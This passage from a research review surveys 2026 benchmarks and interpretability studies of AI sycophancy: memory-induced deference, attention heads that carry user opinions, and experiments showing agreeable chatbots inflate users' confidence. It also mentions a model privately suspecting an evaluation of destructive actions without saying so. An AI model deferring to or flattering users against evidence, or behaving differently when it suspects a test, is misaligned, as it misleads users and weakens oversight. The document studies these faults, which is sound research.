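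This result is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide, because students weren't randomly assigned to reveal their politics. The regression also doesn't account for students who give everything high marks, who would rate both the description and the explanation highly. But the differences within each pair of ratings point the same way, which generosity alone wouldn't explain.

The study has other limits as evidence about long collaborations. Two weeks is short, and the participants were all students. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the assistant's half of every history, so the other four models were working from another model's replies. The team couldn't test the memory features of commercial assistants, which may work differently from its own profiles. The researchers also chose the conflicts and topics, so the students had mostly not been working on them with the chatbot, whereas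 the analyst's history is full of discussion of the question she wants answered.

### What a memory system leaves out

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how a summary can do more damage than the conversation behind it. Its benchmark, MIST, has 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morality. For each question, one model plays a user with a plausible misconception, and another plays an assistant that politely corrects it, for up to four turns each. The model under test then receives the question, which doesn't mention the user's view, along with either the whole conversation or only what a commercial memory system extracted from it.

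The table gives the results for moral questions in March 2026. Each figure is the share of questions that a model answered correctly without context but then answered the way the user would have. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are the memory systems.

| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
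| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |

The effect was much smaller on science and medicine questions. GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 1.5% of them when given the whole conversation and on 2.8% to 4.3% when given memories.

Mem0 reduced a typical moral conversation to one or two notes, totalling about 47 tokens and drawn mainly from what the user had said. To find out what was lost, the researchers varied the conversations for GPT-5.2. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), which suggests that the memory held little of what the assistant had said. With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's replies, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 dropped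 to 6.9%.

A prose summary covering both speakers cut the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, even though it was about as short as the extracted notes, so shortening the conversation was not the main problem. The summary also did slightly better than Mem0 on a separate test of recall. The rate also depended on how the conversation was presented. On moral questions, it was 12.6% when the conversation came with minimal instructions and 21.4% when the same conversation was presented as "memories".

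Memories of a user who was right could also correct a model. Where GPT-5.2 had given the wrong moral answer, a memory from Mem0 led it to the right one in 87% of cases, and the whole conversation did so in 72%. When the user was wrong and the assistant had agreed, the memory led the model to the wrong answer in 44% of cases, and the whole conversation did so in 16%. The model was therefore better at telling good beliefs from bad ones when it had the whole conversation than when it had only the extracted notes. The figures for users who were right rest on only about ten questions, because GPT-5.2 made few mistakes to begin with.

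I suspect part of the gap between moral and scientific questions comes from how a model interprets the notes. If the prompt contains a moral question and a note on the user's moral principles, the model may interpret the question as a request for an answer based on those principles, which nobody would do with a question about DNA. Answering moral questions this way would still be a serious fault in an assistant that people consult about what they should do, but it differs from trusting the user's beliefs about the world.

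The analyst's case is closer to the scientific questions, though less clear-cut. A memory might record that she expects no job losses and omit every objection the assistant raised. In a new chat, the assistant would then have her conclusion but no record of its earlier objections.

### Errors after the right memory arrives

Models also misuse memories that a system has retrieved correctly, so better extraction wouldn't solve everything. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions that sound related to something the user once said. In the paper's example, a user recalls learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and the model is later asked, in neutral terms, whether it is.

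On factual questions like this, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory and between 56% and 63% with seven memory systems. The share of answers that followed the user's old remark rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%. Giving the model the full dialogue did almost as much harm, raising that share to 33%, whereas in MIST the whole conversation had been fairly safe. One probable reason is that MIST's assistant had already corrected the user, so a model that read the whole conversation also read the correction.

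When Qwen3-8B, a small model, was tested with three of the systems, more than 60% of its errors occurred after the system had found the relevant memory. In one set of questions, a stored preference conflicted with verified evidence. A system called A-Mem retrieved both every time, but Qwen answered only 26% of these questions correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 83% correctly with the same system, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

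In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) left out retrieval and put 4 to 16 memories directly into the prompt, as some commercial assistants appear to do. They asked 18 models 200 neutral questions whose answers should not depend on the user's stored beliefs. The median model failed on 98% of them, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%.

These figures don't show how often an assistant defers in ordinary use. The team used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that make models fail, and kept the most effective ones. An item also counted as a failure if any one of three answers failed. If the three answers were independent, a model that failed on 26% of single answers would fail on 59% of items, which is GPT-5.2's score.

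The control in this benchmark is more informative. It consists of another 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using a memory. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of these but all of the sycophancy questions, so being good at using memories doesn't protect a model from overusing them. Filtering memories by topic didn't help much either, because a stored opinion about the minimum wage resembles a question about the minimum wage just as closely as a stored fact does. Showing models only the memories most similar to the question reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but raised failures on the control questions from 20% to 97%.

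Instructions involve a similar trade-off. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, its accuracy with the full dialogue rose by 32 points on the questions with conflicting evidence. On questions that called for a personal answer, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured a broader fault that they call over-personalization. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%, but only about a quarter of the 1,700 questions concern sycophancy. The others check for needless references to the user and repetitive answers, so the sycophancy scores are more relevant here. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting false claims connected to the user's profile fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. Its score for not automatically taking the user's side in moral and social dilemmas fell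 from 83 to between 43 and 51.

### Reasoning that changes while the answer still sounds fine

Most of these benchmarks rely on a correct answer, and the analyst's forecast doesn't have one yet. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using the model's own reasoning without memory as the baseline. They drew questions about trade-offs in careers, law, money and daily life from public sources, and kept the 422 where all three raters agreed that the answer shouldn't depend on who is asking. A model answers each question first without memory, then with a line about the user, such as their age, occupation or disability.

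Another model labels every step of the written reasoning with the kind of value it appeals to, from 11 categories that include preventing harm and getting a task done. This turns the two answers into two sequences of labels, $v_1,\dots,v_n$ and $u_1,\dots,u_m$. The distance between them is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\max(n,m)}\,\min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}\mathbf{1}[v_i \neq u_j],$$

where $\pi$ is a way of lining up the two sequences in order, and each mismatched pair costs 1. One step can line up with several, so making the same kind of point twice costs nothing. If the reasoning without memory goes harm, harm, task and the reasoning with memory goes harm, feelings, task, the best alignment has one mismatch and the distance is 1/3.

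Even two runs of the same prompt differ a little, so the team used that difference as a baseline. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, meaningless additions such as filler words raised the distance 11% above the baseline, which was not a significant increase. A line about a major life event, such as a bereavement, raised it by 78%. Personal attributes fell in between, and all ten kinds produced significantly more change than noise in all four models. The shifts were larger in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-4B than in GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. The final answers often remained plausible, so a user who saw only the answer would probably not have noticed the change.

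The experiment doesn't measure deference, because it varied who the user was and not what the user believed. A researcher could adapt it to do so by replacing the line about age with a note that the user expects no job losses. The distance would show only that the reasoning changed, but adding a matching note with the opposite opinion, as in the counterfactual-user tests, would show whether it moved towards the user. The labels also describe the reasoning that a model writes down, which may not be what produced the answer.

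### Adviser or debating partner

The effect of personal information may depend on what the user wants the model to do. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models an invented user profile with details such as age, job and personality. GPT-4o mini then compared each reply with a reply to the same prompt without the profile, and chose the one that showed more of a given quality. If it chose the reply written with the profile 50% of the time, the profile made no difference.

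When users asked for personal advice, the reply written with the profile was more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. The profile therefore made replies gentler and also more likely to question the user. When users asked whether they had behaved badly, the profile again made replies gentler but had no consistent effect on blame.

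That last result differs sharply from the behavior of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which often stopped finding any fault with the user when given memory profiles. The models were different, so the comparison is loose. But Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models how to use the profile, which adds to the suspicion that the instruction to personalize caused much of the leniency in the student study.

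In debates, the models had to defend an assigned position against a user who said only that they strongly disagreed. In 73% of pairs, the reply with the profile was more open to the user's position than the reply without it. For Qwen3 235B, the only model checked, a few demographic details were enough to produce an effect, while adding neutral text had none.

Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal information makes a model more independent as an adviser and less independent as a peer. That is plausible, but they never changed the role while keeping the question the same. The advice and the debates covered different topics, and the judge looked for acceptance of the user's framing in the advice but openness in the debates. A reply can also be open to a position without conceding anything.

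Their longer experiment suggests that this often happened. Qwen3 235B defended a position for ten rounds while a second copy of the model argued against it. The defender gave up more often as the rounds went on. Knowing the challenger's profile did not raise the odds of giving up, but rebuttals built around personal experience made them about 2.4 times as high as generic rebuttals did. In a similar test, the defender had to stand by a user's long-term goal, such as avoiding injury, against an immediate wish, such as extreme workouts. Rebuttals from personal experience made the odds of giving in to the wish about 4.6 times as high.

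These rebuttals changed both the reasons given and the person giving them. A personal account is some evidence, and the defender could not know that its opponent had made it up. The defender may therefore have conceded more often because it gives anecdotes too much weight, whoever tells them, and not because it was deferring. The analyst's assistant will face the same difficulty whenever she writes that she has seen three local restaurants absorb a wage rise without losing staff. It should give that some weight, but less than it would give a survey, because she chose the restaurants from memory.

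### Where fitting an answer to a person becomes deference

An assistant that has worked with the analyst for six months should use what it has learned about her. Xiang and colleagues give a useful first version of the limits on that use. The assistant can rely on a memory to answer a question about the user's own preferences, as long as the preference is current. It should not let a memory settle a question of fact, outweigh verified evidence, or apply outside the situation it came from. For example, a user's preference for concise writing is no reason to skip the detailed requirements of a team report.

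The counterfactual user helps explain why the line falls there. Some facts about a person help determine which answer is right. If the analyst finds charts easier to read than tables, "use a chart" is good advice for her, and an analyst who preferred tables should get different advice. A stranger who asked what would suit her should hear the same thing she does. But the effect of a wage rise on jobs doesn't depend on her preferences or opinions. If her stored opinion changes the forecast by more than it is worth as evidence, the assistant is deferring, even if she never mentioned the opinion in the current chat.

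A memory can be relevant to one request and irrelevant to the next. A note that she is preparing the case for the wage rise should affect how the assistant writes her talking points, but not how it estimates job losses. She may make both requests in the same afternoon, about the same document.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that models often failed by deferring to a stored claim of expertise. Knowing that the analyst is a trained economist is a good reason to explain less, and may also be a reason to give her judgement more weight. But once the assistant has read the evidence behind her judgement, that judgement, like any opinion, deserves little extra weight, however often a stored note repeats it.

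Whether the rise is worth some risk to jobs is partly a question of values, because it depends on how much one cares about low-paid workers, small firms and prices. When the analyst asks what she should recommend, the assistant can properly reason from her values, because they are part of her question. The council member may have other values, so a memo written for him should make clear which conclusions depend on hers.

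The hardest cases to judge are those where a harmless preference changes the content of an answer. Suppose she likes short answers, and the assistant leaves out a warning that the payroll records cover only large employers. It may have cut the warning for length, or because the warning counts against her view. A researcher could request an equally short answer for someone who also likes brevity but has the opposite forecast. If both answers lack the warning, the assistant is cutting too much for everyone, but if only hers does, it is deferring.

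## Evidence from inside the model

Two assistants could give the analyst the same forecast in the same words, one because of the payroll records and the other because of her opinion. Inspecting the computations behind their answers might reveal the difference. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but only the companies that make Claude and ChatGPT can do it with those models, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

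A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which it revises over a few dozen successive layers. If a property of the text, such as agreement, shifts these numbers consistently, researchers call that shift a direction. Each layer also contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens; Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in total.

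A probe is a simple formula that predicts from a model's activations whether, for example, a reply is sycophantic. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene, either by adding a direction to the activations while the model answers (steering) or by switching off an attention head (ablation).

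### Agreeing with true and false claims

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model represents sycophantic and genuine agreement differently. Using arithmetic and simple facts, they labelled the model's agreement sycophantic if the user's claim was wrong (18 − 12 is 5) and genuine if it was right (18 − 12 is 6). These labels make sense only if the model can answer correctly on its own, so the team kept only questions that the model, asked neutrally, answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts and for which it clearly favored the right answer over the next best one.

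For each behavior, they took the average activations at the end of replies that showed it and subtracted the average for replies that didn't:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{present}} - \bar h_{\text{absent}}.$$

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for deferential and real agreement were almost identical, so the model represented agreement there with little distinction between the two. Their cosine similarity was about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25, it had dropped to about 0.07.

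The team then steered three models by adding the direction for sycophantic agreement or subtracting the one for genuine agreement. The table shows the average change in the targeted behavior over all layers, in percentage points, followed by the largest average change in any other behavior.

| Model | More sycophantic agreement | Less genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 |
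| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 |

This is weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms than it looks, because a single one could produce much the same numbers. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. If a single mechanism controlled all agreement with users, strengthening it would mainly increase agreement with false claims, since agreement with true ones could hardly rise, and weakening it would mainly reduce agreement with true claims, since agreement with false ones could hardly fall.

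A harder test on common misconceptions avoids most of this problem, because Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies before steering. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered this to 45.3% and barely changed the share of replies that agreed with a true claim (6.2% to 6.0%). Adding the genuine direction raised the share that agreed with a true claim to 9.1% and the share that agreed with misinformation by 0.9 points. The two directions seem to have different effects, but steering left most of the sycophantic agreement in place.

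Another problem is that agreement is labelled sycophantic here exactly when the reply is false, so the direction might represent false statements in general. The steering results count against this, because pushing the models towards false statements should also have made them contradict users who were right, and they rarely did. But nobody can label the analyst's forecast this way until its outcome is known. The definition in *THESIS-MoE* (2026) would suit her case better, because it depends on whether the user's stated belief changed the answer, not on whether the answer is true.

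### How an opinion reaches the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, process a user's opinion internally. It uses multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user added an opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

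Their main tool was patching. They ran the prompt with the opinion, but at one layer they replaced the activations of the prompt's last token with those from a run without the opinion. If this brought back the right answer, the activations at that layer must have carried whatever had changed it. Let $\Delta$ be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the user's. The share of the preference that patching restores is

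$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}.$$

As a control, they wrote prompts with no opinion in which the right answer had moved, for example from D to B, so the model correctly changed its letter. In the control, patching Llama had an effect only from layer 17 onwards, where the model retrieves its answer. With an opinion in the prompt, patching began to have an effect at about layer 12. The opinion therefore took effect before the model retrieved an answer and biased the retrieval towards the user's option.

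A small set of early attention heads carried the user's opinion. The table shows how often the models still gave the user's wrong answer after Chen and colleagues patched the most influential heads. The last two columns come from switching off one head at a time. They show, in percentage points, the largest gain in accuracy when the prompt contained a wrong opinion and the largest loss when it contained no opinion.

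| Model | Still wrong after patching | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 18 | 5 |

Switching off several of Llama's attention heads together removed most of the sycophancy and reduced its accuracy on plain questions only slightly. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

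These heads do more than copy an answer's letter. In Llama, eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, and when the user gave an opinion only after the model had answered correctly. The heads seem to carry a pointer that later layers use to look up the user's preferred option.

It is less clear that these heads carry opinions in particular. Chen and colleagues also compared Llama with its version from before assistant training, and seven of the top ten heads were the same. Assistant training had more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest, from 0.051 to 0.116 on the scale above. But the prompts in this comparison included the claim "The answer is (B)" without attributing it to a user, so the heads may carry any claim about the answer, whoever makes it. All the opinions in the study were also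 wrong, so it didn't test whether a model without these heads would still accept a good correction. It might not, because the pruning experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad made two models less responsive to professors and textbooks as well as to users.

Pushback that stated no opinion worked differently. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", just four of Llama's ten most influential early heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. Gemma gave way to this kind of pushback on only 12 usable questions, too few to analyse. If the analyst questions a forecast without saying what she expects, her assistant might abandon the forecast through this second mechanism, and a monitor built to detect the influence of stated opinions could miss the change.

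### Is there a private view to find?

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a deferring model often doesn't settle on its own answer before adopting the user's, so there may be no earlier answer for a researcher to find. When they translated Llama's activations directly into answer choices, all four options looked about equally likely up to layer 16, whether or not the prompt included an opinion. By the time one option stood out, the opinion had already influenced the choice.

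The method would miss an answer held in some other form, so the model could still have a hidden one. But the simpler reading is that the model can retrieve the answer when nobody has stated an opinion, but retrieved something else this time. This would fit the earlier finding that models give a wrong answer about as often when only a grader will see it. Pushback is different because the model has already given its own answer by then, and some attention heads still encode it.

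Models that write out their reasoning may also form a view and later abandon it. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied four such models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on science questions where a user suggested a wrong answer after a few turns of personal conversation. In one example, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village. The model favours the right answer until its reasoning mentions the village, then switches to the user's suggestion.

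Duszenko searched for such turning points by cutting the reasoning off before and after each sentence and letting the model finish it 20 times from each place. He counted a sentence as an anchor if adding it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. In the Llama-based model, 87% of the sycophantic replies contained at least one anchor.

Duszenko also trained probes to detect the coming switch. They were right 55% to 68% of the time at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% at the anchor, compared with 50% for guessing. He concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it, though the prompt probably contributes, since 68% is well above chance. These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' early heads, because an opinion can be present in the activations before it determines the answer.

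Probes don't always reveal much more than the written reasoning does. In a related test, a probe on the Llama-based model's activations was right 92% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier that used only word counts. For Falcon-H1R-7B, the word-count classifier did better than the probe, at 76% compared with 67%.

### From facts to opinions, and from short prompts to long ones

The models in these experiments answered questions with known answers. In July 2026, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn tested whether a probe trained on such questions also works for opinions (*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*). In their factual conversations, the assistant corrects a false claim, the user pushes back, and the assistant either holds firm or gives in. In the opinion conversations, the assistant starts out neutral and either stays neutral or adopts the user's view.

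A probe's score is how often it ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing would score 0.5. In Gemma-3-12B, the probe trained on facts scored 0.91 on opinions, nearly matching the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on facts scored only 0.61 on opinions, while the one trained on opinions scored 0.92. A probe that works well on facts can therefore do little better than guessing on opinions, so researchers have to check this for each model.

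Even the probe trained on opinions detects only that the assistant has moved from a neutral position to the user's. An assistant might make the same move after hearing a good argument, so the probe doesn't quite measure deference. It is also unclear which kind of probe would suit a forecast about jobs.

The meaning of a direction can also change during a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to general yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which an assistant makes strange claims, including one about chakras in which it ends up calling itself a god. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, classifying false answers as true.

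Lampinen and colleagues think this happens because the model is playing whatever role the conversation gives it, though it could be mistaken for a change of belief. When they replayed an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the activations flipped back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A made-up story had much less effect than a conversation in which the model appeared to have taken part. The researchers used only a few conversations, most of them written by other models or by people, and chose the main ones to be extreme.

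The probe failed on the topic under discussion but kept working on everything else, which is worrying for the analyst's assistant. Someone could fit a probe in January and check it on general knowledge in June, and it would pass even though it might by then be wrong about the minimum wage. Steering has a similar weakness, since in some cases the same intervention had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

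### Turning activations into text

Probes can find only what researchers have trained them to look for. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that doesn't need a question in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average error

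$$\lVert h - \text{rebuild}(\text{describe}(h)) \rVert^2,$$

on the assumption that a text from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain much of the same information. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The descriptions can include things that don't appear in the model's replies. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, the descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test, though its replies never mentioned this. The figure was below 1% in real conversations.

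As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used the method to study agreement with users. One of Anthropic's experiments studied "reward-model sycophancy", but its model had learned to get high scores from an automated grader, for example by adding chocolate to recipes.

The method's descriptions often mention facts the model has inferred about the user, such as their occupation, so they might show that an assistant has registered the analyst's opinion even when she hasn't stated it in the current chat. To show deference, a researcher would still have to change the opinion and see whether the forecast changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test in which a system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty,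 converted the edit back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Replacing "expects no job losses" with "expects job losses" in the same way would roughly simulate a user with the opposite opinion inside the model. The edit might not work reliably, though, because steering succeeded only about half the time in another experiment, which tried to change the rhyme in a poem.

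The descriptions also contain false details, and a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch than a false claim about the text it read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur over several tokens and check them by other methods. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activation oracles as models trained to answer questions about activations. A researcher could ask one directly whether the assistant is deferring. But such a question suggests its own answer, and the oracles Anthropic's team trained made things up confidently and were sensitive to wording.

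Describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. The students in Jain and colleagues' study passed that within two weeks, so a researcher with six months of the analyst's chats would have to choose which moments to examine.

No study appears to have looked inside a model during a real collaboration of even a few weeks. The closest work uses short scripted conversations. For instance, *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) predicts from early activations whether a model will give in to a few turns of prepared pushback. Chen and colleagues' patching would test deference more directly, but it needs a matching run without the stated opinion. Researchers can create that run for a single question by deleting a sentence. For the analyst, they would need a version of the six-month history without the opinion, which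 doesn't exist.

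## Experiments on whether the AI moves the user

By June the analyst and her assistant agree that jobs are safe, but she may be the one whose view changed. The assistant may have taken that view first and argued her out of doubts she had in January, or months of agreement may have turned a hunch she already had into a firm forecast. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in separate studies, some with a chatbot that argues against participants and others with one that agrees with them.

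### What an assistant's agreement is worth

When an independent adviser agrees with someone, that person has good reason to become more confident. Suppose an adviser endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4 (0.80/0.20), so a user who was 60% sure should become 86% sure.

Now suppose that half of the adviser's answers are automatic agreement, while the other half are as good as before. It endorses 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so a yes multiplies the odds by only

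$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.90}{0.60} = 1.5.$$

The user should rise from 60% to 69%. If she doesn't know about the automatic agreement, she will still go to 86%.

A no from this adviser is as strong evidence as one from a fully independent adviser, because only the independent half of its answers can be a no. It rejects 10% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so a no cuts the odds that the claim is true by a factor of 4, and the user's confidence in the claim should drop to 27%. An analyst who knows that her assistant is too agreeable should therefore give its objections full weight and treat its agreement as weak support.

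To calculate this properly, she would need to know how often the AI agrees automatically. A single reply doesn't show this, and the rate probably varies by topic, since models seem to defer more easily where they are unsure.

### How confirming evidence misleads a careful reasoner

The facts an assistant mentions can also strengthen a user's belief, even if the assistant never says it agrees. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out how this affects someone who follows Bayes' rule but doesn't know the chatbot is choosing its examples to suit her.

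She starts with some data $d_0$, which leaves her with several hypotheses of varying probability. She states one of them, and the more probable she finds a hypothesis, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot replies with an example $d_1$ of the kind she would expect if that hypothesis were true. She takes it for a fair sample of the world and updates. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have stated and the examples she might have received,

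$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0),$$

so her average belief in any hypothesis $h$ is the same as before. But each individual becomes more confident. Take 100 people who all think it 60% likely that jobs are safe. About 60 of them say so, and 40 voice the opposite worry. After enough confirming examples, 60 are nearly certain that jobs are safe and 40 are nearly certain that they aren't. The actual effect of the wage rise on jobs has played no part in this.

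Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a game based on a classic psychology experiment. They saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Most people's first guess in such games is narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed participants more sequences, and they revised their guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

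| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default behavior) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot.

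The confidence results are stronger than the discovery results. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could easily be due to chance, and more people dropped out of the random group before the final rating. The game also suits the theory unusually well, because every sequence that fits "even numbers increasing by two" also fits the real rule, so confirming examples can never expose the mistake. By contrast, if the analyst's forecast is plainly wrong, an honest assistant will have trouble finding enough true facts to support it.

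*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations, including some with a user who suspects the chatbot. The user starts out 50% sure of a true claim. In each round, she voices an opinion and the chatbot receives two new facts, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth. With probability $\pi$, the chatbot gives whichever report best supports that opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random. The team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of $\pi$ and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that the claim was false.

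A user who assumed that the chatbot was impartial was almost never misled when $\pi$ was zero, but was misled half the time when $\pi$ was 1. Limiting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but even at $\pi = 0.1$, a chatbot that selected among true facts misled her significantly more often than an impartial one did.

The suspicious user, who began by treating every value of $\pi$ as equally likely and learned from the pattern of replies, did far better. A chatbot that invented facts still misled her more often than an impartial one when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5, but above that she usually detected the bias. A chatbot that selected true facts was harder to detect, and it misled her more often than the impartial one at every value of $\pi$ from 0.2 upwards.

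The claim that even ideal reasoners are vulnerable needs a qualification. The first user calculates perfectly but is wrong about what kind of source she is dealing with. The second understands her source correctly, so Bayes' rule limits how often she can be misled. If she starts at even odds, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the chatbots she considers possible. Sycophancy can raise the rate toward that limit but not past it. Chandra and colleagues reply, in effect, that even a tiny rate matters for a product with a billion users. Real users also lack her accurate model of the chatbot. The analyst, for example, would have to detect a slant in her assistant's choice of studies, even though each study may be sound.

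### What agreeable chatbots do to people

The best-known experiments on this question are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had blamed the person in their position, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

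On seven-point scales, people who received endorsement rated themselves 1.0 to 2.0 points more in the right and 0.5 to 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences were smallest in the live chats about real conflicts. Participants trusted a reply less when the researchers said it came from an AI and not a person, but it influenced them just as much. They also rated the endorsing replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

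These figures compare endorsement with criticism. No group received a neutral reply or went without a reply, so the experiments can't show whether endorsement made people surer or criticism made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

A longer experiment did include those groups. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. Their certainty also didn't build up over the three weeks. In the team's separate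 study of conflicts, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party more than a neutral conversation did. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the criticism.

The sycophantic chatbot did change whom people wanted to ask for personal advice. Its users' preference for friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. If something similar happens at work, the analyst might consult her colleagues less often and miss their independent opinions, even if her assistant never changed her mind about anything.

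Talking with a chatbot may also make people more confident in their opinions, whether or not the chatbot is sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants' confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale after discussions of three or four exchanges. The rise did not differ significantly among an objective chatbot, an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones.

### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer together

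If agreeable chatbots mainly push people further in the direction they already lean, two people with opposite leanings should end up further apart after using one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,510 people and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, or what earnings to forecast for a company. Each person faced ten of the decisions. For each one, they said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted about three minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

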